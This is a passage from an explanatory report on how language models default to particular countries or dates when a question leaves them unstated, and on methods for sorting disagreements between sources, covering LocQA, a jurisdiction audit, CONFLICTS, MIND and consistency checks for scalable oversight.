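Sixteen bilingual annotators translated the questions and found the answers for countries with at least a million native speakers of each language. They had to keep the questions vague about the country, so in Hebrew, for example, they used a general word for "parliament" because "Knesset" would have implied Israel. They could answer "N/A" where a question did not apply, such as one about the first president of a country that has never had a president.

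Some languages narrow down the place much more than others. Spanish has 20 countries in the dataset, English and French have seven each, and Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese have one each. The dataset has 49 combinations of language and country, which the paper calls locales. Each locale has answers to 44 questions, for a total of 2,156 answers. The United States, Canada and Switzerland each appear under two languages, so the dataset covers 46 countries.

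The researchers put the questions to 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, with no other instructions. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, picked out the answers in each response. Its judgments matched human judgments in 92% of a sample of 80.

### Measuring a preference for the United States

Counting how often a model gives the US answer to a question in another language would exaggerate its preference, because countries often share an answer. The drinking age is 21 in Indonesia as well as in the United States, so a model that answers "21" in Indonesian may be thinking of either. LocQA's measure corrects for this by subtracting the share of US answers that coincidence would produce:

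US bias = observed share of US answers − expected share of US answers

The observed share is the proportion of questions for which the response includes the US answer. The expected share is the fraction of a language's countries that have the same answer as the United States, averaged over the questions. The researchers calculate the difference between the two shares for each of the 11 languages other than English and then average the results, so Spanish, with its 20 countries, counts no more than Japanese.

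Suppose four countries share a language, and one of them has the same answer to a question as the US. The expected share is then 0.25. A response that includes the US answer scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and one that leaves it out scores 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. If all four countries have the US answer, a response that includes it scores 1 − 1 = 0, because it doesn't indicate which country the model assumed.

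Across the 32 models, the observed share averaged 50% and the expected share 26%, so the average bias was 0.50 − 0.26 = 0.24. Bias in individual models ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

A response counts towards the observed share even if the US answer is one item in a list, so 24% of the responses weren't necessarily wrong. A model that gave the answer for every relevant country and the United States would get the highest possible score. The expected share is what a model would get by answering for one of the language's countries at random.

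Responses with no recognisable answer push the score the other way. They made up 18.2% of responses from the models trained as assistants, and as many as 51% from one model. A model can therefore look less biased because it refuses or stays vague.

### Adding the US answer or replacing the local one

The researchers also sorted the US-centred responses by type. The shares below are averages across models.

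| Type | What the response does | Share of responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intrusion | Gives the correct local answer and adds the US one | 17.5% |
| Selection | Chooses an answer that fits the United States over other valid ones | 8.7% |
| Erasure | Gives the US answer in place of a local one | 6.5% |
| Framing | Explains the local answer by comparison with the United States | 1.4% |

Intrusion, the most common type, is also the least harmful. In the paper's example, someone asks in Korean for "my" international phone code. The model answers that the code depends on location and lists the codes for Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan. The user gets the right code and learns why there are several, so it is hard to call this an error.

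Erasure is worse, as when one model was asked in French when "the constitution" was signed and gave the date of the US Constitution, 17 September 1787. Selection can be harder to spot, because a model that answers "911" to a Spanish question about the emergency number is right for Mexico but wrong for Spain, which uses 112. Together, erasure and selection account for about 15% of responses. That figure is a better guide than the 0.24 to how often a user gets only an answer that fits the United States.

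The bias also varied by subject, from 0.30 for questions about the state and country to 0.05 for questions about law. The law figure is limited evidence of low bias on legal questions, because that group has only three questions, on jaywalking, paid holidays and pepper spray. The US answer also matched the local one so often (54%) that the bias in that group could not have exceeded 0.46. Other legal questions, on the drinking age, parental leave and the minimum age for a driving licence, are in the state and country group, which had the highest bias.

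### Preferences among countries that share a language

A second measure compares countries within one language. A country's regional score is its share of the matches in the models' responses divided by its share of the matches in the dataset. If a country accounts for 8% of matches in the responses but only 5% in the dataset, its score is 1.6. A country is overrepresented in the responses if its score is above 1 and underrepresented if it is below 1. An answer that several countries share counts for each of them.

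| Language | Countries with high scores | Countries with low scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | United States, Spain, Mexico, Argentina | Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua, El Salvador |
| English | United States | South Africa, New Zealand, Australia |
| French | France | Haiti, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Mali |

Countries with more speakers of the language tend to score higher, by about 0.19 for every tenfold increase in speakers. The paper therefore calls models "demographic probability engines", but the number of speakers explains only 41% of the variation between countries. Wealth or the amount of text each country puts online might explain some of the rest.

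### How training as an assistant changes the answers

A base model has learned only to continue text. Instruction tuning is further training that teaches it to follow requests and answer as an assistant would. To see what this changes, the researchers compared base and instruction-tuned versions of open models. They first showed each version three sample questions whose answers are the same in every country, such as "What is 2+2?"

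In every model family, the instruction-tuned version had a higher US bias. Its regional scores were usually closer to 1, meaning it treated countries sharing a language more evenly. Larger models also had a higher US bias than smaller ones.

The paper calls the higher US bias of instruction-tuned models a "Cultural Alignment Tax", but much of it may come from longer lists. These models gave more answers per question, and that increase was closely correlated with the increase in US bias (0.95, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Since the measure counts a US answer anywhere in a list, a model that lists more countries can score worse while giving more users the answer they need. Still, models tend to add the United States to their lists, even in languages that few Americans speak.

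### An audit of 60 legal and administrative topics

During the 2026 tax season, accountants in Canada had to correct AI-generated advice that applied US tax rules to Canadians, according to the magazine *CanadianSME*. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, cite this as an example of a fluent answer that relies on the wrong country's rules. Their June 2026 audit measured which country's rules models use when the user doesn't name one.

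They wrote 60 short prompts about taxes, employment, healthcare, courts and public services, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms", and removed anything that pointed to a country. They gave each prompt in English and Chinese to four American models (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three Chinese ones (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B).

They also varied the system prompt, an instruction that a developer gives a model before the user's message. They ran the test once without a system prompt, once with an instruction to be helpful and answer "directly and concisely", and once with the instruction "Give only one answer: state your single best response." The 60 prompts, seven models, two languages and three system prompt conditions produced 2,520 responses.

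One bilingual annotator read all the responses without knowing which model had written each one, and recorded which country's rules each response relied on. A response that mentioned the IRS, the US tax agency, counted as American even if it didn't name the country. A second person relabelled 150 responses and agreed with the first on 125 of them.

The table combines the results for all seven models.

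| Language | System prompt | US rules | Chinese rules | Another single jurisdiction | Several jurisdictions | No particular one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | None | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 46.2% | 25.5% |
| English | One answer only | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Chinese | None | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Chinese | One answer only | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 42.9% |

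The language of the prompt affected which country's rules the models used more than the developer's location did. When the Chinese models had to give one answer to an English prompt, they used US rules 81.1% of the time and Chinese rules 0.6% of the time. All seven models, with every system prompt, used Chinese rules more often when the prompt was in Chinese and US rules more often when it was in English.

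### What an instruction to give one answer hides

The instruction to give one answer raised the share of English prompts answered with US rules from 23.6% to 74.5%, although it contained no information about the user. Without the instruction, nearly half of the responses to English prompts compared several jurisdictions, which shows the reader that the answer depends on place. With it, those comparisons almost disappeared.

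The 74.5% figure reflects which country models choose when they have to choose one, not how often they assume the United States in ordinary chats. Many tests and some products ask for one short answer, so people who use them don't see the model's uncertainty and might think it had good reason to believe the user was American.

In Chinese, the instruction made little difference overall. Models used Chinese rules in 51.0% of responses even when they were free to compare countries, so a Chinese speaker living in Germany could easily get an answer based on Chinese rules in an ordinary chat. But with the instruction, that share rose from 42.9% to 58.8% for the American models and fell from 61.7% to 46.1% for the Chinese ones, which gave more general answers instead.

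The system prompt asking for a helpful, concise answer had much less effect than the one demanding a single answer. With it, models used US rules for 25.2% of English prompts and Chinese rules for 45.2% of Chinese ones.

### How far the audit applies to real questions

The prompts read like encyclopedia headings. A comparison of several countries is a natural response to "Minimum wage setting mechanisms", but perhaps not to "My boss hasn't paid me for overtime." Real questions may therefore produce fewer comparisons. They may also contain clues to the country, such as an agency's name or a currency, which the researchers removed from the prompts.

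The Chinese prompts use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. Some also use terms from mainland law, such as 行政复议 ("administrative reconsideration"), the subject of a Chinese statute. A model could have inferred the country from the script or legal terms as well as from the language.

Wang and Suresh suggest that models associate English words such as "income tax" with the United States because so much English training text is American. Their audit cannot test this explanation, since hidden instructions from the companies that run the models could also have affected the answers. They also did not study users, so their results don't show how many people would notice that an answer was for the wrong country, or how many would act on it.

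### What models know once they have the place

A model that assumes the wrong country may still have learned the right answer. SituatedQA showed this for an older system, and newer studies report similar results.

*LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models adapt their answers to facts about the user from earlier conversations. Some questions depend on the user's country, such as "which of our banks has the best interests rates?" The table gives the average for four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

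| What the model received | Answers that fitted the user's country |
| --- | --- |
| The question only | 9.8% |
| The question and an earlier conversation that hinted at the country | 82.6% |
| The question and the country | 99.7% |

No model could have known the country from the question alone, so the 9.8% mainly measures how often the model's default suited the user. The more useful finding is that most of these answers assumed a US or other Western setting without saying so. The 99.7% doesn't show that the answers were correct, because the judge checked only which country each answer seemed to be for. An answer that recommended an Indian bank with poor interest rates would still count as fitting a user in India.

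Hints about the user's country were less reliable than a plain statement of it. One user had talked about volunteering "here" in a conversation about the Dictionary of Canadian Biography, then asked for the best law school "in the country". GPT-5.4-mini had that conversation in its prompt and still named Harvard, Yale and Stanford.

Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, compared questions in a local language with English questions that began with "I live in" and the name of a country. Each question had an American option and a local one, and the model had to choose the local one. Naming the country raised most models' scores by more than 10 percentage points, and in one case by 68. These are the results by country from their detailed tests of Google's Gemma 2 9B.

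| Country | Local language, no country named | Country named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bangladesh | 62.1% | 88.3% |
| France | 59.7% | 89.5% |
| Russia | 55.1% | 85.8% |
| Turkey | 56.0% | 91.3% |

Guessing between two options would be right half the time, so the language alone helped the model very little. But the questions concern names, cities and customs, and a similar test on tax law might give different results.

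The effect also appeared for the United States. Adding "I live in the United States" to questions in English raised the share of American answers from 59.9% to 89.5%. If the model had assumed that every user was American, the extra words would have made little difference.

Putting a local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, in front of the question also removed most of the gap. Someone who asks about a fine "in rupees" may therefore get a better answer than tests of questions without such clues suggest, though several countries use rupees. In creative writing, however, naming the country made the models' stories more alike and more stereotyped.

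LocQA includes a similar test, with prompts such as "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" More accurate models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of their mistakes were US answers. The total number of US answers could still fall. For example, if one model makes 30 errors, including 6 US answers, and a better one makes 10, including 4 US answers, the share doubles from 20% to 40% even though the number drops.

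### Inferring the place from language or known location

The simplest policy is to infer the country from the language. This will usually be right for a question in Japanese, but a question in Spanish could refer to any of 20 countries in LocQA alone. The policy also fails for people who live in one country and write in the language of another. They may know the local rules less well than others do, and so be less likely to notice the mistake. Wang and Suresh recommend treating language as only a weak signal of the country.

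A system may instead have the user's location from a setting, an IP address or an earlier chat. LUCid's results suggest that models use a location well once they have it, but that finding it in old conversations is difficult. For questions that depended on the user's age, country or religion, a standard search put the relevant conversation in its top ten results less than 1% of the time, and the best memory system did so about 8% of the time. Okite and colleagues deliberately chose conversations that had little to do with the question, so ordinary searches probably do better.

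A user's location may not be the place they are asking about. A Canadian on holiday in Florida may want to know about Canadian taxes, and a student in London may be asking about a flat in Madrid. Some users will also not want a system to use their location at all. A place named in the question should therefore take priority over any other information the system has.

### When to ask and when to state the country

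Asking users which country they mean avoids most of these mistakes, but it takes time and can be annoying. If Zhang and Choi's estimate of context-dependent questions is right, a system that asked every time would do so unnecessarily at least four times out of five. Wang and Suresh also warn that repeated questions could burden newcomers who don't yet know the local terms.

Whether to ask depends on how likely the assumed country is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do. Let p be the probability that the assumed country is right, L the cost to the user of an answer for the wrong country, and c the cost of being asked. Asking is worthwhile when

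(1 − p) × L > c

If the assumed country is right 90% of the time, asking which country the user means is justified only if a wrong answer would be more than ten times as bad as the inconvenience of asking. A wrong drinking age in a pub quiz probably isn't that bad, but a missed deadline for a claim against a landlord is bad enough to justify asking even if the assumed country is very likely to be right.

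Stating the country in the answer reduces L, because someone who reads "In the United States, the age is 21" can see that the answer may not apply to them. This takes only a few words and also lets a checker compare the answer with others for the same country.

Some newer evaluations reward models for making clear that an answer depends on the country. *WildSEEK* (2026), which tests how models answer requests for information, penalises a response that treats US agencies or laws as the norm when the question doesn't indicate a country. The penalty doesn't apply if the response prominently says that the information is specific to the United States or tells the user to check local rules.

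But a warning alone is not much use. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating. The paper faults both an answer that gives one deadline for everyone and a refusal to discuss housing law. It prefers an answer explaining that the deadline depends on the jurisdiction, the lease, the date of notice and where the tenant brings the claim.

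Wang and Suresh recommend that a system use the country the user has named or, if the user hasn't named one, ask or give a short warning about scope. If it answers for one country before it knows the user's location, it should name that country at the start. This seems a sensible default, although they note that it still needs testing with users. The place named must also be specific enough for the question. "In the United States" is sufficient for the emergency number, but the tenant needs the rule for a particular state.

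## CONFLICTS and MIND: sorting disagreements by their cause

Two correct answers can look incompatible for reasons other than a missing date or country. They may use different names for the same thing, or describe two people who share a name. A checker that can tell why two answers differ can better judge whether either is wrong. Researchers were already sorting disagreements this way in 2008, when a University of Washington team looked for contradictions on the web and found that nearly all of them were harmless.

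### Where Mozart was born

*It's a Contradiction—No, it's Not* (Ritter, Downey and colleagues, 2008) describes AuContraire, a program that looked for conflicting values of single-valued relations. It worked with short statements, such as "Mozart was born in Salzburg", that another program had extracted from 117 million web pages.

AuContraire had no list of single-valued relations, so it estimated which relations were single-valued from how their values were spread. Of 70 statements about Mozart's birthplace, 66 named Salzburg, three Germany and one Vienna. Statements about where he lived were more evenly divided, with 20 for Vienna, 13 for Prague and five for Salzburg. If one value dominates for most subjects, the relation probably allows only one value per subject.

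The researchers kept the 20 highest-scoring relations out of 1,000 common ones, including "was born in", "died in" and "was founded by". Fifteen of the 20 really were single-valued. They then took a tenth of the cases in which a subject had several values and checked every pair of values by hand. Only 110 of the 8,844 pairs, or 1.2%, were genuine contradictions. These were the main reasons why the others were not:

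| Cause | Example | Why both can be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synonyms | Mozart died of renal failure and of kidney failure | The two terms mean the same |
| One place inside another | Alan Turing was born in London and in England | London is in England |
| Different kinds of value | Mozart was born in 1756 and in Salzburg | One value is a year and the other is a city |
| Shared names | John Sutherland was born in 1827 and in 1878 | There may be two men |

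The 1.2% partly reflects the decision to count pairs. If 20 people share a name and were born in different years, their birth years make 190 pairs, all of them harmless. The researchers left out subjects with more than 20 values, but smaller groups of namesakes still add many pairs to the total.

Change over time is missing from the table because Ritter and colleagues either left dates within sentences to the extraction program or ignored them, and birthplaces don't change anyway. AuContraire would probably not have treated "is chief executive of" as single-valued, since pages from different years name different people. The study therefore gives little evidence of how often dates cause spurious contradictions. Even its facts about places can depend on time. Salzburg is in Austria today, but when Mozart was born it was an independent archbishopric in the Holy Roman Empire, which may be why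 three statements gave his birthplace as Germany.

AuContraire discounted an apparent contradiction when it had evidence that the values were compatible, such as a dictionary entry for a synonym or a list of places showing that one contains another. This evidence was often missing, and the list of places covered only 41% of the locations in the data. At the setting that best balanced missed contradictions against false alarms, the program found 29% of the genuine contradictions, and 48% of the pairs it flagged were genuine. Shared names caused 49% of the false alarms, missing facts about places 34%, and missing synonyms 14%.

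The program did much better on an artificial set in which half the pairs were contradictions. It found 51% of them, and 92% of its flags were right, which means it wrongly flagged about 4.4% of the compatible pairs. At rates of 51% and 4.4%, it would find 56 of the 110 contradictions in the real sample and raise about 387 false alarms, so only one flag in eight would be right. A contradiction detector that scores well on a balanced test can therefore be of little use on ordinary text.

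### Five ways for search results to disagree

AuContraire only estimated whether two statements conflict. A system that answers questions from search results also has to decide what to tell the user, and that depends on why the results disagree. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) divides disagreements into types and describes a suitable response to each. Its benchmark, CONFLICTS, contains 458 questions, with an average of 9.2 Google results per question.

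| Type | Questions | Expected response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No conflict | 161 | Answer directly, without suggesting doubt |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combine the answers, without presenting them as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research results | 115 | Describe the disagreement neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | Give the latest answer; mentioning older ones is optional |
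| Misinformation | 5 | Ignore the false source |

The questions come from SituatedQA and other existing datasets, including one about fast-changing facts. Two annotators with linguistic training labelled each question independently and then settled their differences, and a third reviewed the result. They read an extract of up to 512 tokens from each page, because Google's short previews often left out the detail that explained a disagreement. For "When did Toyota first come?", the previews gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other years. The full articles showed that these years marked different events in the company's history.

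About 65% of the questions had some type of conflict, but the researchers chose datasets likely to produce disagreements, so this figure is not an estimate for ordinary searches. The count for misinformation was low, probably because search engines try to keep unreliable pages out of the top results.

### Outdated and complementary answers

Answers are complementary if one person could accept all of them at once. A system asked who has the biggest airport can name King Fahd International in Saudi Arabia for land area and Atlanta for passenger numbers. An outdated answer, however, conflicts with the newer one. When the researchers searched for the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage, one page gave 35, another 37 and another 38.

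Each of those numbers may have been right when its page was written, but CONFLICTS treats them as incompatible because the question is about the present. The European broadcasters judged answers about the pope the same way.

Many questions that depend on place count as complementary. If a question leaves out the country, the expected response covers several countries, but if a fact has changed over time, the latest value is enough. This difference makes sense because a system can usually find out today's date but may not know where the user lives.

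The right label also depends on the date in the question. The page that gave a total of 35 countries also gave a total of 32 for 2022, so 32 would be the right answer to a question about that year.

A response can contain only accurate figures and still handle an outdated source badly. When asked how many people had visited the International Space Station, one model reported 258 as of May 2022 and added that other sources gave "over 260", as if these were conflicting estimates. A better response gave 279 as of March 2024 and included dates for the older totals.

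### How well models classified and answered

The five models in the original study chose the correct type for 53.1% to 65.3% of the questions. Always choosing "no conflict" would have scored 35%.

Cattan and colleagues then asked models to answer the questions. In one test, the model received only the question and the search results. In another, it first predicted the type of conflict and used that prediction to write the answer. In a third, it received the correct type. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each answer followed the expected response, and its judgments matched human judgments in 89% of a sample of 100. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash in its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons before answering, so essentially the same model produced and judged these answers.

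| Type | No type given | Predicted type | Correct type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

Most of the benefit of giving models the correct type came from questions on which people hold conflicting opinions. For outdated information and misinformation together, it improved the score by only six points, or about four questions. A model told that some of its sources are old must still find the newest answer and state it plainly. In the 40 unsuitable responses the researchers read, models often expressed unnecessary doubt or listed several possible answers when questions had outdated sources.

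### Cheaper models for the same task

Using a large language model to classify every disagreement adds cost and delay. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests whether "decision models" could do it instead. These models give a probability for each option on a fixed list without writing text. The study compares all 11 decision models that one commercial service could run on the task on 25 October 2026 with Google's Gemini models, using 406 of the CONFLICTS questions.

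The table shows three of the decision models and two Gemini models. The F1 score for outdated information runs from 0 to 100 and reflects both how many such cases a model found and how often it was right when it chose that label.

| Model | Accuracy | F1, outdated information | Cost per 1,000 questions | Seconds per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liquid d1 Ultra | 67.0% | 62.7 | $0.18 | 0.46 |
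| OpenAI GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 66.3% | 72.7 | $0.41 | 0.35 |
| ScaleDown Classify-1 | 50.0% | 27.5 | $0.24 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.3% | 59.0 | $1.66 | 1.55 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70.0% | 66.1 | $3.65 | 2.18 |

Two decision models were significantly more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash, one was significantly less accurate, and the other eight were not significantly different. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash beat eight of the 11. The researchers also tested combinations in which Gemini 3.8 Flash answered the quarter of questions where a decision model had the lowest confidence. Eight of these combinations were statistically tied with Gemini 3.8 Flash alone, at 25% to 37% of its cost. These ties are weak evidence of equal accuracy, because a test of this size can't reliably detect differences of less than about five points.

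So a large language model is not always necessary for this task, but even the best model put three questions in ten in the wrong category. It is also unclear how much a predicted type improves the final answer. With one model as judge, predicted types from Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the share of suitable answers from 87.9% to 91.6%, but with another judge the share fell from 91.1% to 89.7%.

Khatri and colleagues expected publication dates to help models recognise outdated information, and tested this by removing the dates from the search results. Accuracy didn't change significantly for any model. They suggest that models recognise old information from the text, through words such as "former" and "as of" or from the conflicting values themselves. With only 55 questions of this type, the test could have missed a small effect. It also measured only whether models labelled the type of disagreement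 correctly. A model may be able to recognise that an answer has changed just by seeing two different totals, but it usually needs a date to choose the current one.

The study also tested cases where one source is wrong. For 96 questions whose sources had agreed, the researchers rewrote one source to give a plausible false answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52.1% of these cases as misinformation and 28.1% as having no conflict. It put the remaining 19.8% into the other three categories, for which the expected response may include the false answer as a valid alternative, an opinion or an older fact. The false source may not be the cause, since the model put 21.9% of the unaltered cases into those categories too. The decision models labelled between 7.3% and 66.7% of the altered cases as misinformation.

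### MIND and advice in two languages

CONFLICTS includes many questions that people already expected to cause disagreement. MIND looks for disagreements that nobody has noticed yet, by comparing collections of documents in different languages. Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues tested MIND on the documents behind Rosie, a chatbot that answers mothers' questions about pregnancy and infant health. After filtering, the collection had 542,055 passages in English and 333,175 in Spanish.

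MIND first groups the passages by topic. A language model then writes yes-or-no questions from an English passage and answers them, first from that passage and then from related Spanish passages. The model puts each pair of answers into one of four categories: contradiction, cultural discrepancy, no discrepancy or not enough information. Cultural discrepancies include differences in policies and institutional rules as well as in customs and values, so a difference between the laws of two states would count as one.

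The researchers first tried three models on 185 specially written test pairs. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 96.2 for contradictions and 86.9 for cultural discrepancies, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 88.3 and 80.9. But these pairs were unusually clear. The cultural ones came from a database of recorded differences between societies, such as whether children or older adults make the pottery. On a sample of the real health passages, GPT-4o found no discrepancies of either kind.

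The main test used Llama and 500 English passages on each of three topics. The table leaves out pairs that lacked enough information.

| Topic | Contradictions | Cultural discrepancies | No discrepancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pregnancy | 71 | 35 | 5,990 |
| Infant care | 136 | 70 | 4,313 |
| Pediatric healthcare | 50 | 33 | 3,937 |

MIND flagged 395 of these 14,635 pairs, or 2.7%. In one contradiction, an English passage says that one alcoholic drink a day while breastfeeding is not known to harm the baby, while a Spanish one says that no level of alcohol in breast milk is considered safe. Neither culture nor policy explains that difference, and a mother could get different advice from Rosie depending on her language.

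### Answers that could both be true

Under MIND's instructions, the model should call two statements a contradiction only if they cannot both be true in any context. If they "could be true in different settings" because of geography, culture or history, the model should call them a cultural discrepancy.

This is a very weak test. Call the two answers A and B. Read literally, the instruction says that they do not contradict each other if

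A is true in some setting s₁, and B is true in some setting s₂.

The test does not require s₁ and s₂ to be the settings that the answers are about. As a result, any two contingent claims (claims that are true in some circumstances and false in others) pass it, including a claim and its denial. For example, "The minimum age for buying alcohol is 18" and "the minimum age is 16" pass even if both are about England in 2023, because each could be true somewhere.

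A real error can therefore be mistaken for a difference of context. Suppose one biography of the composer Mozart says that he was born in Salzburg and another says Vienna. His son Franz Xaver was born in Vienna, so "Mozart was born in Vienna" is true if it refers to the son. The second biography's claim still counts as an error unless there is evidence that the biography is about the son.

The model did not follow the instruction literally, since it flagged almost twice as many contradictions as cultural discrepancies. Under a literal reading, even the prompt's own example of a contradiction would not count as one. One answer says that a contraceptive injection carries a higher risk of blood clots than a hormonal coil, and the other says that the injection is safe just after childbirth. Both could be true of different groups of women. A more reasonable reading is that two answers are compatible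 if their subject usually varies between places, as school rules do. But this reading makes errors easiest to excuse in law and official advice, where a wrong answer can do a lot of harm.

One of the study's examples may be such an error. To the question "Are all newborns required to undergo cardiac screening tests?", the English answer was yes. The Spanish answer was no, because California requires only that medical staff offer the test. MIND labeled this a cultural discrepancy, but the human annotators labeled it a contradiction. Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues agree with MIND, arguing that both answers can be correct depending on the state. But the question is about all newborns, so a single state without the requirement makes the English answer false. The original English passage also says only that newborns undergo the test before going home, and the model added the requirement.

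The phrase "historical variation" in the instruction creates a similar problem with outdated answers. An English passage in Rosie's collection says that there are drugs that cure hepatitis C. A Spanish passage describes older drugs that work for 30% to 50% of the people who complete the treatment, and MIND's answer based on that passage was that no cure is mentioned. The researchers attribute this difference to time. But someone who asks Rosie about hepatitis C today needs to know that a cure exists, so the older advice should be corrected whatever label it gets.

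Khatri and colleagues found direct evidence that models too often classify answers as compatible. In one experiment, they replaced the choice between five types with yes-or-no questions, including whether all the answers could be correct. For that question, a decision model called Jev 1.13 gave "yes" an average probability of 0.81 when the sources were complementary and 0.69 when they expressed conflicting opinions, although the right answer for conflicting opinions was "no". With these yes-or-no questions, the model labelled 89 of 102 cases of conflicting opinions as complementary.

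### Requiring evidence of different settings

Under a stricter test, two answers would count as compatible only if there is evidence that they describe different settings. The evidence might be a date or place in the passage, or another source showing when or where a rule applies. The table applies this test to four pairs from the MIND study. The last pair compares English and German Wikipedia, on which the researchers also tried the program.

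| Answers | Label in the study | Evidence of different settings | Result with the stricter test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A child with impetigo can return to school after 24 or 48 hours of treatment | Cultural discrepancy | Neither passage gives a place or date | Undecided |
| A four-year-old should have at most one or two hours of screen time a day | Cultural discrepancy | American pediatricians lowered their limit for this age to one hour in 2016 | The two-hour limit may be out of date |
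| Autism affects 1 in 88 or 1 in 68 American children | Contradiction | The CDC published these estimates in different years | Compatible once dated |
| Freemasons must, or need not, believe in a supreme being | Cultural discrepancy | The German passage is about a liberal branch that dropped the rule in 1877 | Compatible if the English answer is about another branch |

MIND's explanation for the impetigo pair, that medical advice or school policies might vary, is plausible but is a guess. The researchers were more careful about the autism figures. They thought the two figures probably came from different years, but kept the label "contradiction" because the passages did not give the years.

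The stricter test leaves more pairs undecided, since many web pages have no date and don't say where their advice applies. A checker with limited evidence will also miss some compatible answers, as AuContraire did when its incomplete list of places caused false alarms. It should not label a pair a contradiction just because it can't reconcile the two answers. If it marks the pair undecided, a reviewer will know that someone needs to look for a date or a place.

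### What human review catches

In MIND, people make the final decision. They review the cultural discrepancies as well as the contradictions, so mistaking one for the other does not hide a pair from them. This is a good reply to much of the criticism above. Two of the researchers, both graduate students in public health, reviewed the pairs that MIND had flagged and an equal number from the "no discrepancy" category.

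The reviewers corrected many mistakes. In one case, MIND had compared how long scabies takes to appear with a figure for West Nile virus. In another, it had reported a cultural discrepancy between the claims that children nap until about age three and that they give up naps at around four, which the reviewers judged consistent. They also suggest adding a category for differences of context that are neither cultural nor contradictory, and the published dataset includes notes on such cases.

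Review only partly solves the problem, however. The paid annotators who labelled the earlier samples were told, like the model, to call a pair a contradiction only if the two statements could not both be true "under any circumstances". They agreed with one another fairly well (0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but people who apply the same weak test can agree and still excuse the same errors.

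Some false contradictions also remained after the review. The study reports conflicting advice on whether women should take a full dose of zinc during pregnancy, but the English passage appears to be about women with Wilson disease, which doctors treat with zinc, while the Spanish one is about supplements for colds. Another supposed contradiction concerns a painting by Benjamin West in Greenwich. The English article names a work in a chapel that shows St Paul after a shipwreck at Malta, and the German article describes an altarpiece of St Paul on "Melite". Melite is an old name for Malta, so the two articles almost certainly refer to the same painting.

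Reviewers also checked only about 395 of the 14,240 pairs that the model labelled "no discrepancy", or roughly 3%. If the model gives that label to a real error, a reviewer will probably never see it. Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot fully supervise a large collection of documents.

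## What unstated context does to consistency checks

Comparing answers is most useful when nobody can check them one by one, because there are too many or the questions are too hard. Supervising an AI system under these conditions is known as scalable oversight. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, propose comparing a model's answers with one another. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. Nobody could have said in 2023 whether that was a good forecast, but to be consistent, the model must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives 40%, at least one forecast is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

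Consistency checks find errors even in systems that play chess far better than any person. Rotating or mirroring some positions changed the winning chances calculated by the chess program Leela by up to 69%, although these changes don't affect who should win. GPT-4's forecasts for different wordings of the same event differed by more than 20 percentage points in 12.5% of cases.

Different answers to "Who is prime minister?" don't always prove an error, because the question doesn't specify a country or date. A chess position, by contrast, contains everything that determines its correct evaluation. Fluri and colleagues specify a year in many of their questions, but they warn that some rewordings might describe different events. One of their examples pairs "by 2035" with "before 2035", and some readers would count 2035 itself only in the first.

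How much context two answers share depends on how the checker collects them.

| What the checker compares | What the answers usually share | What the check tends to miss | What it may flag although both answers are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated answers from one model | Training data, date, wording, assumed country | Stale answers and answers for the wrong country | Answers in which the assumed country happens to vary |
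| Different models on one day | Date and wording | Stale answers that most of the models give | Answers for different countries, or for an earlier date that one model states |
| One model in several languages | Training data and date | Stale answers | Answers for different countries |
| One system on several dates | Wording | A stale answer that never changes | Correct updates |

### Asking one model several times

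A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) used this variation to look for invented facts. GPT-3 wrote 238 encyclopedia-style passages, then 20 more versions of each. In one form of the test, a model judged whether each new version supported a given sentence in the original. Facts GPT-3 had learned should appear in most versions, while invented ones should vary. A later method, *FactSelfCheck* (2025), checks individual facts.

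Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other. In the simplest version, P(c) is the share of answers in group c, and the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

The result is zero when all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they spread over more groups. The first row below uses an example from *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), which builds on this method. The other two rows are invented.

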